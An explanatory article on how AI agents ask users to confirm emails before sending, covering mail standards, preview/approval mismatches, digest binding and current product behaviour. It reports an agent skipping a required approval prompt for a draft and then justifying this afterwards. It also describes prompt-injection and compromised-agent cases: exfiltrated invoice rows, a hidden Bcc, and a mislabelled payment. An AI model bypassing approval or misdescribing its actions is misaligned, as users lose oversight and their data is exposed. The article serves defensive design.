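# When the message an AI agent sends differs from the one its user approved

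## What a confirmed send consists of

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. With access to a person's accounts, it can search their mailbox, open files, and send emails, chat messages or posts under their name. A sent message is hard to take back, so many agents ask the user to confirm before sending. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as the most common safeguard for agents whose actions have outside consequences, and as the main point at which human judgment enters their work.

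Asking the user to confirm a message helps only if the message sent is the one the user approved. The two sometimes differ, because the confirmation screen may omit a recipient or an attachment, or software may alter the message after the user clicks. Following one email from request to delivery shows where these differences can arise.

### From request to delivery

Suppose a user types "tell Dana that Tuesday works." This request is the first step in a confirmed send, and it leaves most of the email undecided. The user hasn't given an address or a subject line, or indicated whether the agent should reply to an existing thread or start a new one.

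The agent fills those gaps in the second step, when it proposes a tool call, which is a structured request for software to do something. The request has named arguments such as "to", "bcc" and "body". The model's chat text alongside the call doesn't affect the email. If that text mentions only Dana but the "cc" argument contains another address, that address also gets a copy.

In the third step, the user sees a preview of the proposed message. Software can build the preview directly from the arguments of the tool call, or the model can describe the message in its own words. This agent-written summary can be wrong in all the ways that other model output can. Hossain and colleagues favour the first method. Their interface takes the tool, the file and the recipient from a record of the calls that the agent actually issues, never from the agent's account of them. The Model Context Protocol, a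 standard for connecting language models to outside tools, recommends but does not require that applications show confirmation prompts and that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It prescribes no particular interface, so product makers can use either method.

In the fourth step, approval, the user accepts one proposed message, typically by clicking a button. A standing permission such as "always allow" is not approval in this sense, because it covers messages that do not exist yet.

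The fifth step is delivery. A connector, the software between the agent and the mail service, turns the tool call into an email and hands it to the service. The message then travels by the rules in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), better known as RFC 5321. The sending program issues a MAIL command with the return address, an RCPT command for each recipient, and a DATA command followed by the message itself. Once the receiving server has acknowledged the end of the data, it must either deliver the message or report that it could not. The protocol's command for aborting a transaction has no effect after that acknowledgement. Unless the mail service offers a short "undo" delay, approval is therefore the user's last chance to stop the message.

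The five steps are the same on chat services and social networks, though these use their own interfaces instead of this protocol and often have a channel or an audience setting instead of a recipient line.

### The parts that matter to the user

An email has more parts than most people look at. *Internet Message Format* (RFC 5322; Resnick, 2008) divides a message into header fields and a body. The only required header fields are the date and the author's address, so a message with no "To" line and no subject is valid.

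The first part of a confirmed send is the account it is sent from. The "From" field names the author, and a separate "Sender" field names anyone else who transmits the message; Resnick's example is a secretary who sends mail for another person. An agent does much the same job as the secretary, but if it works inside the user's own account, the header may well name only the user. If the user has a work account and a private one, the approval ought to cover which one is used. An optional "Reply-To" field gives an address for replies, which the recipient's mail program uses instead of the "From" address, as Crocker (2009) explains in *Internet Mail Architecture*. A wrong "Reply-To" address diverts replies without visibly affecting the outgoing email.

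An email can list recipients in three fields. "To" holds the primary recipients, "Cc" holds others who get a copy, and "Bcc" holds those whose addresses the other recipients should not see. Some mail programs remove the "Bcc" line from every copy, some leave it only in the copies that go to the blind recipients, and some send an empty "Bcc" line, which shows that there were blind recipients but does not identify them.

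Resnick allows a reply to copy the "To" and "Cc" addresses of the original message into its own "Cc" line, and leaves the behaviour of automatic reply commands to whoever writes the mail program. So if Dana wrote to nine people, the instruction "reply to Dana" does not settle whether the others also get the reply.

Any of these fields can also contain a group address, a single address that stands for many mailboxes. (The header format has a separate "group" notation for naming a set of addresses, but it has had little use (Klensin and Murchison, 2026, *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*).) A group address looks like any other, so a reader who doesn't already know it is a list has no sure way to tell.

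The content consists of the subject, the body, any quoted thread, attachments and links. The format has no field for the quoted thread. Two header fields, "In-Reply-To" and "References", record which earlier messages a reply belongs to, but they hold only identifiers. If the reply includes the old text, it is part of the body, underneath the new text, and the standard treats the body as lines of text without further meaning. A preview that shows only the first few lines of a long body will therefore tend to leave out the quoted thread and keep the part the user expected. Crocker describes attachments as further body parts in a tree, so a preview of "the text" can be exact and still miss a file. The words a recipient clicks in a link need not match the address that opens.

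### Header and envelope

Mail servers deliver an email to the addresses in the RCPT commands, whatever the "To", "Cc" and "Bcc" lines contain. Those lines are part of the header. Klensin divides a mail object into an envelope and content, and the header belongs to the content. The envelope consists of the addresses in the MAIL and RCPT commands. Similarly, the postal service delivers a paper letter to the address on the envelope, even if the page inside has a different one.

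Mail software usually fills in the envelope from the header, which is why the two so often agree. But Klensin says explicitly that they have no inherent relationship, and warns receiving systems against trying to deduce one. Crocker points out that a RCPT address might not appear in the visible header, so an email can reach someone it does not name. Crocker adds that some or all of the "To" and "Cc" addresses might be missing from the RCPT commands, in which case the email does not reach everyone it names.

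Blind copies and group addresses are the two common causes of a mismatch between the "To" line and the envelope address. Crocker's *Delivered-To Email Header Field* gives an example of the second. An author sends a message to a mailing list, and both the "To" line and the envelope contain the list's address. The list's server replaces the envelope address with a member's address at a university's alumni service. The alumni service then replaces that with the member's address at an unrelated mail provider, where the message arrives. The message has had three delivery addresses by then, but its "To" line has not changed.

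Even a carefully designed approval screen often cannot show who is on an outside mailing list. It can show every address in the tool call, and can perhaps flag one as a list if the user's own organisation runs it. The transfer protocol includes a command for requesting a list's members from a server, but Klensin notes that sites may want to disable it because spammers have used it to harvest addresses.

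The rules are stable. Successors to both 2008 standards are in preparation, and the new transfer standard is in the publication queue, according to *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)*, the working page of the IETF, the internet standards body.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Finding out what went wrong with a confirmed send requires comparing four things: the preview, the tool call when the user approved it, the tool call the connector carried out, and the message that arrived. If all four agree and the user understood them, the confirmation worked.

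A preview is incomplete when it omits, shortens or misdescribes part of the message that will be sent. When the user approves, the tool call already contains content they do not see, such as an extra recipient or a file, so the wrong message can go out even if nothing changes afterwards.

A change after approval is a difference in content, recipients or attachments that arises between approval and delivery. In the simplest case, the user sees an accurate preview, and the agent or other software then edits the arguments before the connector acts on them. The countermeasure, called binding, is a technical link that makes an approval valid only for the exact message approved. Hossain and colleagues build this into their system by tying each approval to the arguments the user reviewed.

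Sometimes the connector carries out the call exactly as approved and the delivery system adds something. This is also a change after approval, but it needs its own name because comparing the approved call with the executed call shows no difference. Many additions are routine. Klensin allows the first server to supply a missing date or message identifier and to complete an abbreviated address, while later relays may add only trace lines that record the message's path. A trace line has an optional clause naming a recipient, and careless use of that clause can expose a blind copy. The connector or mail service may make larger additions, such as a signature or a quoted thread, and some mailing lists alter messages extensively before passing them on. If an addition is predictable and the preview leaves it out, the preview is also incomplete, and the case belongs in both categories.

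Not every difference between the approved message and the sent one should count as a mismatch. Resnick addresses a similar question about message identifiers, each of which belongs to exactly one version of a message. A message keeps its identifier as long as the sender means to convey the same thing, so adding a trace line does not make it a new message. This is a sensible test for approvals too if it also requires the recipients to be the same, since who reads an email matters a great deal to the user who approved it, while its trace lines do not.

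In the remaining kind, the preview is accurate but the user misreads its effect. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A vendor's note contains a prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or email that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the user has approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but the send is forbidden because of where the file's contents came from several steps earlier.

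This case is hard to separate from an incomplete preview. If the prompt gives the file's name but no way to open it, the prompt has arguably shortened the message. If the user could have opened the file and did not, or opened it and failed to connect the rows with the earlier restriction, the preview was adequate and the problem was in the user's reading. A better preview would help in the first situation, but in the second the user would need help understanding what the send amounts to.

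All four kinds of mismatch differ from a send the user was never asked to approve. An agent may run with confirmations switched off, or a fault may let a call through before the prompt appears. The message then has no preview or approval to contradict, and neither a fuller preview nor binding alone would have prevented the send. It is still a confirmation problem if the user had good reason to expect a prompt, but counting it with the four mismatches would make previews look worse than they are.

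### The reply to Dana

Suppose a user asks an agent to tell Dana that Tuesday works. The agent proposes an email and asks for approval with a line it wrote itself, "Reply to Dana confirming Tuesday". The user approves, but the tool call that line describes also copies a group address, quotes an old thread with a price in it, and attaches a file.

| Part of the message | In the preview | In the message sent |
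|---|---|---|
| Sending account | Not shown | The user's work account |
| To | "Dana", without an address | Dana's address |
| Cc | Not shown | A group address |
| Bcc | Not shown | Empty |
| Reply-to | Not shown | Empty |
| Subject | Not shown | "Re:" and the subject of the old thread |
| New text | "confirming Tuesday" | One sentence confirming Tuesday |
| Quoted thread | Not shown | The old thread, including the price |
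| Attachments | Not shown | One file |
| Links | Not shown | None |

The preview accurately describes the email as a reply that goes to Dana and confirms Tuesday. But it omits the group address, the quoted price and the file, and each of these omissions can do harm. The other omissions happen to be harmless, but the user could not have known that from the screen, because a summary that leaves out the "Bcc" line looks the same whether that line is empty or contains an address.

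The same email could have reached Dana in other ways. The preview may have shown a clean reply fully and accurately, and the agent then added the file after the user approved it but before the connector acted. Or the approved call may have held only Dana's address and one sentence, and the connector, following its defaults, replied to everyone on the thread and quoted the thread underneath. Or the preview may have shown everything, but the user thought the group address reached only Dana's small team, when it also included outside customers. If confirmations were switched off, the agent might have sent the email without asking. An investigator who has only the delivered email cannot tell these cases apart, because the email is the same in each. They would also need a record of what the user's screen showed and of the tool call before and after the click.

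## Conditions under which an approval covers the sent message

Designers of digital signatures faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. A digital signature is a value that software computes from a document's data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the data have not changed since. But the signer reads the document on a screen and has to trust that the screen accurately represents the data being signed. Landrock and Pedersen (1998), in *WYSIWYS?*, asked whether "what you see is what you sign", and the phrase became the name for the requirement that the two match. *What is WYSIWYS?*, a page from Cryptomathic, the company Landrock founded, credits both men with the term. Under its definition, a signer must be able to show that the text on the screen was authentic, and must be unable to sign a document that someone has tampered with.

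The user of an AI agent is in much the same position. They read and approve a preview, and the connector then acts on a tool call they may never have seen.

### What a signer sees

Taken literally, the slogan is false, as Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, point out. Nobody sees bits. Software turns the bits into symbols on a screen, and another program may turn the same bits into something else. They therefore propose comparing two displays. If doc is the document's data, F_S the processing on the signer's computer and F_V the processing on the computer of someone who checks the signature later, the requirement is

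F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

where ≡ stands for "has the same meaning as". The two displays need not look alike. A faxed order comes out blurrier than it went in, but it is the same order as long as the recipient can verify that it is complete and unambiguous.

A signature can remain valid even when this requirement is not met. Alsaid and Mitchell, in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, describe a document in which the creator has embedded a macro that later changes the displayed text. Font substitution can make one file read differently on two computers. A document may also take its appearance from a separate style sheet. The standard for signing XML documents recommends signing the style sheet too, because otherwise someone could edit it and alter the document without invalidating the signature. A signing program can accept only static formats such as plain text, but this excludes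 most of the documents people use. It can instead sign a picture of the page, but the picture is bulky and inflexible.

All of this assumes that the signer's computer works correctly. Josang and Alfayyadh warn in *Robust WYSIWYS* that if it doesn't, a signature can wrongly impose liability on the signer or wrongly remove it.

### The time between check and use

Alsaid and Mitchell mention another threat, malicious code that alters the document after the signer has viewed it and before the program signs it. This exploits what is known in computer security as a gap between time of check and time of use. A system checks a condition, the condition changes, and the system acts as though it still held. In a typical case, a program checks a file, an attacker puts another file in its place, and the program then opens the new file because it has the same name.

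Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied the idea to AI agents, where the gap lies between one tool call and the next. They hand-labelled 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated mail, chat, banking and travel accounts. These were the tasks that needed at least two calls and involved no prompt injection. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in between. The labels don't measure how often such changes happen, and there is little research on the question. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security work on coding agents, lists only two papers in this category.

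Human approval makes the gap between check and use much longer. In Lilienthal and Hong's simulated chat workspace, about 1.7 seconds passed between the two calls, but a user may not answer a confirmation prompt until after lunch. The standard fix is to merge the check and the use into one uninterruptible step, which is impossible when the check is a person reading a screen. Software can only prevent changes to what the person read, or check again just before it acts.

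### Four conditions

Some notation helps separate the ways an approval can fail to cover the sent message. Let v be the message as the preview shows it, m the message in the tool call when the user approves, and m′ the message that goes out. A message also refers to things outside itself, such as the members of a group address, the contents of a linked file and the latest replies in a thread. Let s be the state of those things at approval and s′ their state at delivery. Let E(x, s) be the effect of sending message x in state s, roughly who ends up with what information, and let b be the effect the user believes they are agreeing to.

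The approval covers the sent message if b = E(m′, s′), that is, if what happens is what the user thought would happen. Four conditions together guarantee this:

1. The preview shows every part of the message that matters, so E(v, s) = E(m, s).
2. The message executed is the message approved, so m′ = m.
3. The things it refers to have not changed, so s′ = s.
4. The user understands the effect of what the preview shows, so b = E(v, s).

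Put together, they form a chain:

b = E(v, s) = E(m, s) = E(m′, s) = E(m′, s′)

Each condition corresponds to one of the equals signs, and any one can fail while the other three hold. Three of these failures are familiar from the reply to Dana: a preview that omits the attached file, an address that software adds after the click, and a user who mistakes a group that includes customers for their own small team. The third condition fails alone when the email is sent exactly as approved, but a colleague added dozens of people to the group in the "Cc" line while the prompt was pending.

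The equals signs have to allow for differences that don't matter to the user, much as Lioy and colleagues allow for the blurry fax. Otherwise the trace lines that mail servers add would void every approval. The conditions are also stronger than necessary, because a user might correctly guess that an email has an attachment the preview leaves out, and the outcome would then match their belief by luck.

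Two recent papers on agent approvals each make part of the same distinction. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, a working draft about coding agents, separates a call that the approval does not allow from a call that is exactly as approved but does more than the approved text authorized. In Wang's example, a developer approves one exact command for saving changes to a code repository. A script in the repository runs at every save and adds all changed files, so the save includes a scratch file the developer never meant to include. Software that compares the approved command with the executed one finds no difference. The script was already there when the developer approved the command, so s′ = s in the notation above, and either the prompt or the developer's understanding of it failed. Wang treats misleading prompts as a separate failure that comparing fields cannot fix.

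Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, require that a compromised agent be unable to produce an approval and that the approval commit to exactly the action that executes. They modelled their design in Tamarin, a program that searches security protocols for attacks, and proved that an action runs only if the user approved it. The proof assumes that the user decides from the trusted fields on the screen and not from the agent's explanation, that the screen shows those fields accurately, and that only a device's owner can register its key.

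Without the assumption about the trusted fields, Tamarin returned an attack. The agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice". The screen also shows the correct figures, but the user relies on the agent's description and approves. The signature on the approval is valid and covers the real payment, so the binding still works.

### The email to Dana with a digest

Binding usually relies on a cryptographic digest, a short value that software computes from data of any length. The common choice is SHA-256, which produces 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one letter of the input changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. The software computes the message's digest at approval and again before sending, and doesn't send the message if the two differ.

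Software first has to put the message into a standard form, or a harmless reordering of fields would block the email. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and their tools, parses the agent's proposal, discards any natural-language justification, fills in default values, puts the fields in a fixed order and computes the digest of the result. If an email connector replies to everyone and quotes the thread by default, the standard form should include the resulting addresses and text, because otherwise the digest won't cover everything that is sent.

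Suppose the agent proposes an email to Dana that says "Tuesday works", copies a group address with 6 members, and links to a shared planning file. The digests and member counts in the table are invented.

| What goes wrong | Condition that fails | Digest at approval | Digest at sending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software adds a "Bcc" address after the click | Same message | 7c41…e09a | b8d2…331f | Refused |
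| The preview is a summary, "Reply to Dana confirming Tuesday" | Complete preview | 7c41…e09a | 7c41…e09a | Sent |
| The group grows from 6 to 41 members | Same references | 7c41…e09a | 7c41…e09a | Sent |
| Someone edits the linked file | Same references | 7c41…e09a | 7c41…e09a | Sent |
| The user thinks the group is internal, but it includes customers | Understanding | 7c41…e09a | 7c41…e09a | Sent |

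The check stops only the added "Bcc", and only if the agent adds it after the user approves. If the address is already in the tool call at approval, the digest includes it and the two values match. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case where a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to an address it controls and omits it from its description of the email. Binding then ensures that the blind copy goes out exactly as the agent wrote it. The remedy is a better preview. Kodathala and colleagues' preview comes from the tool call itself, lists every recipient in the title, and puts the agent's own description in a box marked as untrusted.

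The misleading summary doesn't change the digest because the summary isn't part of the message. Both designs deliberately exclude the agent's commentary, which is sensible because a reworded explanation shouldn't block an email. But this means the digest can't be used to check whether the explanation was true.

The message's digest is the same whether the group has 6 members or 41, because the message contains only the group's address. Software could look up the members at approval, include their addresses in the digest, and look them up again before sending. This works only if the sender's software can see the members, so it fails for many outside mailing lists.

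Linked files are harder still because the recipient opens the link after every check the sender's software can make. Attaching a copy would settle what Dana gets, since the digest can cover the file's contents and a swapped file would then block the email, but her copy of the plan may soon be out of date. Users often link to a shared file so that others see the latest version, and people often join groups. So a changed reference is a failure only if it goes beyond what the user would have expected, which a digest cannot measure. The software should probably prompt the user again if a group grows from 6 members to 41, but probably not if it grows from 40 to 41, unless the new member is a competitor.

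### Dynamic linking in payments

European payment law has a rule of this form. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out how banks and other payment providers must authenticate their customers. Authenticating a customer for a remote electronic payment produces a code, which Article 5 ties to the payment under the heading "dynamic linking". The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and any change to either one invalidates it. The code the provider accepts must also correspond to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.

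The article also requires providers to protect the integrity of the information shown to the payer throughout the process, so a correct code isn't enough if that information was falsified. Under Article 4, the provider may accept each code only once.

Of the four conditions, the rule covers the preview and the sameness of the message, but only for the amount and the payee. The condition on outside references hardly applies, since an account number doesn't expand into a list of people as a group address does. The rule largely leaves out understanding. For example, if a fraudster talks a payer into a transfer, the payer still sees the right amount and payee, and their code is valid.

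The law does not require a particular technology. According to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), the codes may be based on one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic proofs. The European Banking Authority (EBA) adds that the payer's device does not have to compute the code. Nothing in this approach is specific to payments, and Kodathala and colleagues use dynamic linking as the template for their agent approvals.

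### Why free text is harder than two fields

An amount and a payee fit on almost any screen, but some devices cannot process them in full. A question submitted to the EBA concerns hardware tokens that accept only digits, and so cannot compute a code over a full account number that contains letters. Batch payments raise a problem similar to that of long recipient lists. Article 5 makes the code for a batch specific to the total amount and the specified payees, and EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* records a request to clarify whether the payer must be made aware of every payee. An email with a quoted thread is far longer than an amount and a payee, so its preview has to shorten something or ask the user to scroll.

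Lawmakers could also decide in advance which parts of a payment matter. Nobody can do that for the body of an email, where the problem may be a price in the last paragraph of an old thread. A payer can compare an amount with the bill, but the user of an agent often has nothing to compare the text with, because the agent wrote it from a request like "tell Dana that Tuesday works".

Any edit after approval changes the message's digest, whether it corrects a typo or deletes the word "not". A system that requires matching digests blocks both edits, which will annoy users whose software tidies punctuation before sending. A more lenient system has to judge which edits preserve the meaning, and binding was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. Kodathala and colleagues face this problem when they let a user approve similar actions in advance. The reusable permission fixes every recipient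 but can leave a text field open up to a maximum length, and their proof does not cover what the agent writes there.

The text a message contains can also differ from what appears on screen. Alsaid and Mitchell regard plain ASCII text as safe to sign because it has no active content, but many emails are formatted as web pages, and the recipient's mail program decides how to display them. Long runs of blank characters can push a sentence off the screen. The preview that Kodathala and colleagues built replaces such runs with a visible marker, escapes characters it doesn't recognise as printable, and flags a long text that it has cut short. These changes affect only what the user sees, because the preview can't control how the message appears on Dana's screen.

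### Intent, approval, recheck and receipt

A digest checks only one of the four conditions, so some designs add other steps. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, gives the sequence as intent, approval, recheck and receipt.

The intent is the complete proposed action, which the agent prepares but does not carry out. It contains the targets, the content and the conditions that must hold when the action runs. For the email to Dana, it would list every address, the full text, a digest of any attached file and the 6 members of the group.

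The approval includes the digest of that intent and the identity of the person who approved it. In the example on the slides, the approval expires after 15 minutes, which limits how much circumstances can change before it is used. It also contains a random number that works only once, so nobody can use the same approval for a second email.

The software does the recheck immediately before it acts. In the slides' example, before publishing a make-up quiz for one student, it confirms that the quiz file still has the same digest, that the recipient list still resolves to that student, and that nobody has attempted or published the quiz. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new intent instead of relying on the old approval. With Dana's email, it would find 41 members where the user approved 6, and would ask the user again.

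The group can still grow between the recheck and the moment the mail server expands the address, though that interval is now only about a second. The recheck also covers only what the intent lists. If the intent contains the group's address but not its members, the recheck can't detect a change in membership.

The receipt records what happened, including identifiers for whatever the action created and the effects observed afterwards. According to the slides, it must be checked against the outside world, because the agent's own report is not evidence. For email, this would mean checking the message in the "Sent" folder or, better, the mail server's log of recipients. The receipt comes too late to stop a bad email, but it can reveal one within minutes, when a follow-up or an apology may still help.

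None of these steps tests whether the user understood the effect. Hossain and colleagues try to help the user understand it. Their prompt repeats the user's original restriction word for word, so the user doesn't have to remember it, and states in one sentence what the pending action would do in combination with earlier steps. Each claim links to the recorded events behind it, and the prompt shows where a record is missing. For the invoices bound for an auditor, such a prompt would put "send only the summary totals" next to the fact that the file contains raw rows.

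### A record of what the user saw

An approval that contains only the message's digest proves which message the user's click released, but not what was on the screen, which is the other half of the "what you see is what you sign" problem. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, proposes that the record should state what the user saw and that the approval should cover only that. In his example, a user asks a company assistant for access to a dashboard. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit, and her yes covers only that request. A request for a different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation.

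The words "only that" mean the proposal limits what an approval covers, as well as what gets recorded. If the approval extends no further than the preview, a "Bcc" address that was in the tool call but not on the screen has no approval, even though the digests match. Software could enforce this by comparing the recorded preview with the message before sending and refusing any recipient or attachment missing from the preview. The rule would stop the email with the misleading summary in the table above, because "Reply to Dana confirming Tuesday" mentions neither the group nor the link.

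Comparing the sent message with what the user approved works well for addresses and files, which software can check one by one. If the preview only summarizes the body as "confirming Tuesday", someone would have to decide whether that covers a sentence that also offers Dana a discount. A preview with the full text avoids this question, but the record should note which parts the screen collapsed or cut off, since the user may never have seen them.

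Such a record is also only as reliable as the software that makes it. Kodathala and colleagues have the user approve with a passkey, a secret key held on the user's phone. They note that the phone signs the approval without displaying what it signs, so the user sees only what the approval page shows. A third party can therefore verify that the user's device signed a particular digest, but the user saw the matching message only if the page displayed it correctly. If the agent writes the page or keeps the record, an investigator has little reason to trust either. Even an accurate record doesn't show whether the user read the "Cc" line or clicked without looking at it.

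## What current products show before an agent sends

Products differ in whether they show the user a complete preview, a partial one, or none. Companies describe their confirmation prompts in help pages and developer documentation, but the software is usually closed-source, so outsiders can check these descriptions only by using the product and recording what happens.

### Five agents in May and June 2026

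Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five agents from two companies. The Anthropic agents were the Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer. The OpenAI agents were ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, its agent mode (in which the model operates a remote web browser), and Codex (a desktop agent).

Michael and Roesner used a method called a walkthrough, in which the researcher uses an application step by step, as an ordinary user would, and records what it offers and does. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account and looked through the menus for permission settings. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account made for the experiment, and the desktop agents access to a local folder. Then they assigned tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated them under each permission setting in a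 fresh session. At the end they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access. The Claude chatbot also wrote its tool calls to the browser's console, a log meant for developers, so the researchers could compare what Claude did with what it displayed.

In chat mode, ChatGPT asked for explicit approval before every action that had a permission attached. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off or to approve anything in advance. Their finding fits a user's complaint on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, that ChatGPT requires manual confirmation for every update to a page in Notion, a note-taking and project-planning service. The user asks for a way to trust repeated actions.

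ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, and users could not approve or deny what the agent did there. ChatGPT needed permission for some actions in chat mode but took them freely in this browser. Michael and Roesner's example is access to Gmail; they did not observe agent mode sending a message unasked. But a user who had learned from chat mode to expect a permission prompt would not have gotten one in agent mode, even for the same mailbox.

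The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. In the console log, the tool call had a field named "approvalRequired" set to "false". When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. That explanation is weak evidence, much weaker than the log entry, because a model can give a plausible reason for its behaviour whether or not that reason was the cause. Michael and Roesner conclude that a language model sometimes reviews such calls in the user's place without telling the user. They saw the same behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2, 2026.

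Claude created only a draft, and no email left the account. The user could still edit or delete the draft. The skipped prompt shows that the "Needs approval" setting did not reliably make Claude ask for approval. It does not show that Claude would also skip the prompt before sending, because *Gmail*, the connector's page in Anthropic's directory, lists separate tools for creating a draft, sending a message, replying and forwarding. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not avoid the problem without giving up the tool.

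When Claude Cowork asked for permission to delete files in a folder, its warning implied that the permission would end when the user began a new task. But the old task kept the permission and could use it again if the user reopened that task. Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, cited by Michael and Roesner, also found a gap between the authorizations users select and the ones that take effect.

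The walkthroughs are good evidence of when these agents asked for approval, but little evidence of what an email prompt contained. The screenshots in the appendix show Claude's Gmail settings, the log entry for the draft, Cowork's request to delete files, and the Codex settings, but not the screen before an email goes out. Agents can also behave differently from one run to the next, so a few repetitions cannot establish how often Claude skips the prompt.

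### What the companies have changed since

Whether ChatGPT asks before it acts now depends on the permission setting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything, and under "Allow read actions" it asks only before changes. Under "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT approves low-risk actions itself, while riskier ones may need confirmation or fail. "Allow all actions", which OpenAI offers only for some apps and accounts, removes the prompts.

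The low-risk level applies unless another setting overrides it. OpenAI lists sending an email, a message or a comment as examples of actions that may need additional review. A user on this level should therefore expect a prompt before most emails, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee one. The prompt may also offer "Always allow" to users who have connected a personal account, and choosing it removes later prompts for supported actions.

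OpenAI has also changed the names of the levels. An earlier version of its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* listed them as "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask", so a description of ChatGPT's confirmations is of little use without a date.

Anthropic has gone further in removing prompts. According to its *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude will by default ask before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, except in Auto mode. In Auto mode, Claude can take these actions without asking unless an automated check flags them as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

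This exception matters more now that Auto mode is becoming the default. Anthropic announced in an October 22, 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. If a subscriber keeps that default, Claude may send an email without showing them a preview. Anthropic's published tests cover its coding agent, Claude Code, and provide little evidence about whether an automated check can spot a wrong recipient in an ordinary email.

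A tool marked "Needs approval" does not necessarily prompt the user in Auto mode. *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a training page about Claude, explains that for such a tool, Claude asks the user in Manual mode, Claude decides in Auto mode, and the action simply runs in Skip mode. Hartherz's *Claude*, a guide to setting up read-only access, also warns that "Needs approval" amounts to permission in Auto mode. Neither source is Anthropic's own documentation, but both are consistent with it.

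Anthropic has also added an option that Michael and Roesner looked for but could not find. Users who want to approve actions themselves can switch to Manual mode or, where available, set a tool to "Always ask". The help page does not connect this option with the July disclosure. It is unclear whether Claude still creates drafts unasked under "Needs approval". Anthropic specifically promises that Claude will ask before sending, replying and forwarding, but the entry for drafting has no such promise. The same page does say more generally that every action outside Auto mode needs explicit approval. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* says that Claude can ask each time it needs to create a draft, but Claude did not ask in the June and July tests.

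Anthropic's help centre explains how Claude sends email, but another Anthropic page still describes the Gmail connector as read-only and unable to create, send or modify messages. A user who relied on that page would have no reason to look for a send confirmation.

### Write actions and read-only labels

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* gives the clearest official description of a preview built from the tool call. The mode is for people who connect their own tools to ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol. By default, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before a write action, meaning one that changes something outside the conversation. The user can expand the call to read its full input in JSON, a text format of field names and values. OpenAI urges users to review this input carefully because a wrong write action can destroy, alter or share data.

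For an email, the expanded panel would show every address and all the text in the call, including any "bcc" argument. But the user has to open the panel and find that argument among the others. A long body in JSON is also unpleasant to read, since line breaks typically appear as "\n" and a formatted email may be full of markup.

ChatGPT can remember a user's decision about one tool for the rest of a conversation. If a user approves an email to Dana and asks ChatGPT to remember the choice, a later email to a customer in the same conversation can go out without a preview. Starting a new conversation or refreshing the page brings the prompt back. OpenAI sensibly advises users to let a tool remember an approval only if they trust the underlying application, but a trustworthy application can still send an email that the model addressed to the wrong person.

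ChatGPT uses a label in the tool's description, "readOnlyHint", to decide which actions are write actions. If the label is missing, ChatGPT treats the tool as a write tool. This default is safer because forgetting the label only causes an unnecessary prompt. Labeling a tool read-only when it does more than read is dangerous. For example, if a developer marks a "share_summary" tool as read-only because it doesn't change the user's files, ChatGPT may treat a call that emails the summary to someone as a read.

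The term "read-only" is also unclear, because a tool that changes nothing in the user's accounts can still disclose their data. For example, when a tool fetches a web page, the address it requests can contain text from the user's mailbox, which the site's owner then receives.

Other companies divide tools in a similar way. According to Engadget, Claude's default Gmail settings let it use read-only tools without asking but require approval for write and delete tools. *Safety and approvals*, from the French AI company Mistral, describes a list of functions grouped into interactive and read-only, each with its own "Always allow" switch. In all of these products, a tool's classification helps determine whether the user gets a preview.

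OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a safeguard against later changes to a tool's description. An administrator approves a frozen snapshot of the available tools and their inputs, and changes take effect only after another review. On plans for large organisations and schools, ChatGPT shows administrators what has changed and disables new actions at first. The snapshot does not cover the program on the developer's server, which could start treating the same input differently. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may ask" before write actions on these servers, depending on the permissions, the context and the likely impact.

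### The screens before an email goes out

Journalists' early reviews of ChatGPT's email feature describe the preview in more detail than OpenAI's help pages do. iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT's new send email feature* describes an editor inside the chat that shows the subject line, the full text and an empty box for the recipient's address. The user types the address and can edit the text directly or ask ChatGPT to revise it. The first time the user sends an email, a confirmation dialog shows what ChatGPT plans to send. According to the reviewer, the usual way to send is with a "Send" button at the top of the editor.

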